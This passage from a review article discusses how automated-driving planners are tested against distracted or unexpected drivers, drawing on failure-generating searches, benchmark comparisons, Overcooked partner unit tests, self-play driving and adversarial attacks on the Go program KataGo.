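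One method searches for sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision. It trains a diffusion model to generate them, then trains a faster network to imitate that model, which cuts the time for 1,000 samples from 25 s to 0.28 s. At each step, the planner generates 200 error sequences, simulates the outcomes, and keeps the 40 in which the vehicles come closest. It then chooses the movement that maximises the smallest distance to any position the other vehicle takes in those 40 cases.

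In 130,000 simulations each, the new planner had 11 collisions and the IDM car had 29 (0.846 and 2.231 per 10,000), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither was a practical driver, since the new planner failed to reach its destination in time in 85.6 percent of runs and the IDM car in 86.7 percent. The absolute collision rates are hard to interpret because the IDM car collided about 35 times as often as in the original 800 million simulations, although its configuration was meant to be the same.

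The other vehicle always followed the IDM, apart from a small random variation in one setting. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can use generated failures quickly enough to act on them, but not that it copes with a change in how people drive. The same method could use late responses instead of sensor errors if engineers had a believable way to generate them.

Other researchers do vary the drivers, and use the resulting failures to train planners. In the thesis *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du (2022) modelled the surrounding traffic with drivers who adjust their speed to keep perceived risk below a limit. Each driver could be aggressive or cautious, so ten drivers gave 1,024 combinations, and Du ran a computer search for the one that brought the vehicles closest together and caused the most accidents. Du then altered the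 speeds in the recorded human driving to demonstrate safer behaviour and retrained the planner on the result. Du reports that the retrained planner drove more safely in critical scenarios than a leading planner of the time, with less than a thirtieth of its training resources. However, even the aggressive drivers in the model perceive the risk, unlike a driver reading a phone.

A search that rewards accidents may also find unavoidable ones, which are useless for training. *CriticalScenes* (2026) therefore pairs each collision course it generates with a demonstration of how to avoid it. It builds these encounters from ordinary driving recordings, adapts the planner to them, and then tests the planner separately in closed loop.

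### What driving benchmarks change

Developers usually compare planners on shared benchmarks, but "robustness" in their results often refers to something other than handling unexpected behaviour by other drivers. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests five planners in two ways. The drift test adds random errors to the car's own steering and acceleration commands, somewhat as a crosswind would. The other test runs planners trained mainly in US cities on recorded scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. The table gives overall scores out of 100 in replayed traffic.

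| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | Familiar cities, strong drift | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| PlanTF | Imitation of human driving | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of human driving | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| CaRL | Trial and error in simulation | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 |

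Four of the planners score within five points of each other in familiar cities, but their scores differ widely elsewhere. CaRL may lead because its training included recovering from its own mistakes, but its training reward also closely matches the benchmark's score, which could explain the lead too. The drift test does not change how other drivers behave. The new scenes contain different driving styles, but Canevaro and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of those styles from the effects of new road layouts and denser crowds.

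How the traffic is simulated has a large effect on scores. In the new scenes, replacing replayed vehicles with IDM vehicles that react to the car raised PLUTO's score from 36.7 to 63.0, from well below PDM-Closed to well above it. In familiar cities, the same replacement lowered the Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 82.8.

Neither IDM traffic nor replayed traffic contains a driver who responds late. An IDM driver always notices the automated car. A replayed driver follows the recording whatever the automated car does, and so resembles someone who never looks up. But the benchmark's collision measure counts only crashes for which the automated car is at fault, so it may ignore some crashes in which a replayed driver hits it from behind.

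In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also added noise to the car's own actions, though they state that this does not represent a general shift in driving situations. They trained a small network by trial and error to stay close to recorded human paths. It scored 86.5 in reactive traffic, compared with 32.4 when the same network was trained to copy the recorded actions. Noise also lowered the score of the network trained by trial and error much less than the Diffusion Planner's. This is good evidence that closed-loop practice teaches a planner to recover from its own errors. But the surrounding vehicles followed recordings throughout that practice, so the network could not learn how drivers respond to it.

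Some benchmarks stage dangerous events. *LaWanle* (2026) cites one with 28 kinds of event, in which the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62 percent of cases and a rule-based planner in 81 percent. A benchmark's score may also fail to reflect other road users' behaviour at all. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) points out that avoiding a recorded collision is not the same as driving defensively, which includes leaving room for someone who might enter the car's path.

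Distracted drivers have appeared in small closed-loop studies, such as the simulations by Tian and colleagues and the 2016 probing study with eight people. A standard test with distracted drivers would be fairly simple to build. An IDM driver could repeat its last action for the length of a glance, as the distracted driver in *HMIway-env* does. But sampling distracted drivers at a realistic rate would be inefficient. If each of the 1,182 new scenes in *Shift & Drift* contained a merge and 2 drivers in 1,000 responded too late, the test would include only two or three late responses. Developers could instead make half the simulated drivers distracted and, if the true share were 5 percent, count each crash with one of them as a tenth of a crash.

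### Unit tests with an unhelpful partner

Experiments with unfamiliar partners are cheaper to run in cooperative games. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver the soup. The paper borrows the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where they check a program's behaviour in specific awkward cases. Each test sets up a situation with one clearly correct response. In one, the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent has to get out of the way. In another, the partner stands still, as if away from the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's work.

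The partner who stands still is the closest equivalent to a distracted driver, because the agent can identify the problem only from what the partner has failed to do over time. No agent trained by trial and error scored above 65 percent on the tests. A hand-written planning agent scored 75 percent on those that required memory and 95 percent on the other tests of unusual partners, even though it had almost no memory. The trained agents were small networks from 2021, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems could achieve. The comparison with average reward is still useful because it shows that an agent can earn a higher average reward while handling rare cases worse.

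Knott and colleagues tried three ways to improve the agents. Starting practice games from situations that had occurred between human players generally raised the unit-test scores, but left average reward unchanged or lowered it. Training with 20 partner models that imitated people, rather than just one, improved both measures. The third method used partners with an explicit model of human planning, including its mistakes and pauses. A single such partner made the agent better at handling unusual kitchens, but a varied group of them generally gave no benefit or made things worse. The researchers suspect the group was too diverse for the agent to learn from, and that a larger network and longer training might fix this.

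Training with a mix of ten imitation models and ten planning models gave a higher average reward than training with 20 imitation models, but about the same unit-test scores. The reward was probably higher because the partners used to measure it were also a mix of imitation and planning models. Similarly, testing a car's planner against the same types of simulated driver used in training can make the training look more successful than it is.

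The researchers considered training with a hostile partner but rejected it because such a partner could stand at the delivery counter for the whole game, leaving the agent with no reward to learn from. Similarly, an unrestricted opponent in traffic could ram the car.

### Self-play

In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself, so its partners improve as it does. The largest demonstration in driving is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which used the Gigaflow simulator. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the simulated vehicles covered more than 3 million km between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. One network controlled all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

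*SHRED* (2026) attributes the differences in the copies' behaviour mainly to extra inputs to the shared network, and says that all road users moved under the same simplified physics. Such inputs can set how much each agent values progress or comfort, so one copy drives cautiously and another aggressively. *TerraZero* (2026) says that combining self-play with randomised conditions made the policies robust to distribution shift, but notes that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps.

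The figure of 3 million km measures how well the network drives among its own copies, which were trained together and may share habits that people lack. Such copies can settle on either of the merge's two equilibria. If they settle on the one in which the driver behind brakes, the network may merge into short gaps for millions of kilometres without a crash.

*SPACeR* (2025) raises the same objection, that agents trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people, so it uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. An earlier method keeps the agents close to a small set of human demonstrations. *TerraZero* objects that imitating recordings stops self-play from exploring beyond them. Both concerns apply to distraction. Human data would make ordinary reactions more realistic, but because the recordings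 contain so few late responses, it could also pull the simulated drivers towards always responding on time.

Evidence from other groups for Gigaflow's approach is incomplete. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce it with different software and several changes to the training. The resulting networks performed worse than Gigaflow's, but changing the reward inputs did produce the intended range of driving styles. To represent a driver reading a phone, designers would also have to vary what each agent sees.

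### Adversarial opponents in Go

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a system can play well on average and still have large weaknesses. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

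The opponent led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounded the group. KataGo did not detect the danger until it could no longer save the stones. The strategy worked even though the opponent did not play well in the usual sense, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help. KataGo had trained on an enormous number of self-play games, but copies of KataGo were unlikely to play this way against each other.

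Training against the attack did not remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples but not the general rule for when such a group is in danger.

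A planner trained on one late response might learn to leave room for a driver who brakes after 2.5 s on a straight motorway but still cut in front of the same driver on a bend. Engineers can check for this by holding back whole types of situation from training, then running a new search against the retrained planner, because repeating the old search tests only whether the known failures have gone.

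The comparison with driving is limited because the attackers could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo, while most drivers have neither the opportunity nor the wish to find an automated car's weaknesses. A weakness that only a determined opponent can find may matter little on the road. Distracted drivers expose a different kind of weakness, because they repeatedly make the same late response without meaning to.

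### From hostile drivers to distracted ones

A planner proven safe against every driver who accelerates at up to 1 m/s² is also safe against a distracted driver who holds speed, because holding speed is within that limit. Training against hostile drivers shows only that the planner can handle the attacks used in training, so it does not guarantee safety around distracted drivers.

The planner may also learn the wrong behaviour. A planner trained against drivers who speed up to close the gap would probably stop using 15 m gaps. This would protect it from distracted drivers too, but it would make the car wait needlessly when the driver behind is attentive. Alternatively, the planner might learn to recognise hostile drivers by their acceleration. That cue wouldn't help with a distracted driver, who holds speed for the first second as an attentive one does.

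A more suitable opponent would control only the driver's attention. The search could choose when the driver looks away, for up to 2 s, but the driver would otherwise behave normally. Against a car that merges 15 m ahead and holds its speed, the search would start the glance just as the car moves over. The driver would look up after 2 s and need another second to respond, by which time the 15 m gap would have closed. If the car had planned an escape, the search would also have to find traffic that blocks it, such as a second truck 10 m ahead.

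The search finds the worst moment but does not measure how often it occurs. If drivers glance away from the road for 2 seconds once a minute, at random times, the car has about a 1.4 percent chance of entering the lane during the part of a glance that leads to a crash. This is about 14 times the break-even share for the merge, so the failure would be worth fixing. If drivers glance away only once an hour, the chance is about 0.023 percent, which is below the break-even share. The search therefore has to be combined with data on real drivers' glances. Knott and colleagues also warn that training with a restricted opponent may not prepare an agent for real people.

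Researchers disagree about what would make simulated drivers realistic enough for this purpose. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists several competing aims, including matching the statistics of real traffic, reacting plausibly to whatever the car does, and reproducing the mental processes behind human driving. A simulator could match average speeds and gaps almost perfectly even if none of its drivers ever responded late. For the merge, plausible reactions to the car matter most, but recordings provide the least evidence about them.

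The failures a search generates need to be varied as well as realistic. Wang and colleagues first trained a single model to generate failures for all four directions of approach, but one direction produced so many that the model missed failures from the others, and they had to train a separate model for each. For that direction, the faster version of the model produced collisions more often but captured much less of their variety, with a coverage score of 0.20 instead of 0.90. Judged only by the number of failures, the faster version would look better, although it could miss most of the ways the car might crash.
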